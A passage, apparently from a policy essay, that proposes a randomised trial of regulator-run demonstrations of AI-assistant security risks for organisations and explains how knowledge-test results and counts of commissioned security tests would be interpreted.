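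The hardest part of the trial may be finding organisations that aren't already enthusiastic about security, and a regulator is best placed to find them. The Australian regulators' roundtables in the summer of 2026 attracted more than 380 organisations, over twice the 168 that the basic trial requires. Drawing lots to decide which organisations saw a demonstration first would have added little to the cost.

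The knowledge test and the count of security tests commissioned would be most useful together. If briefed leaders understood their assistants better but commissioned no more security tests and restricted no more permissions, that would support those who blame money and incentives. If they took more of these precautions without understanding more, the demonstration probably served as a reminder, and a short letter from the regulator might be a cheaper way to get the same result. If neither their answers nor their decisions changed, organisations should stop holding the meetings and press their suppliers for safer default settings.
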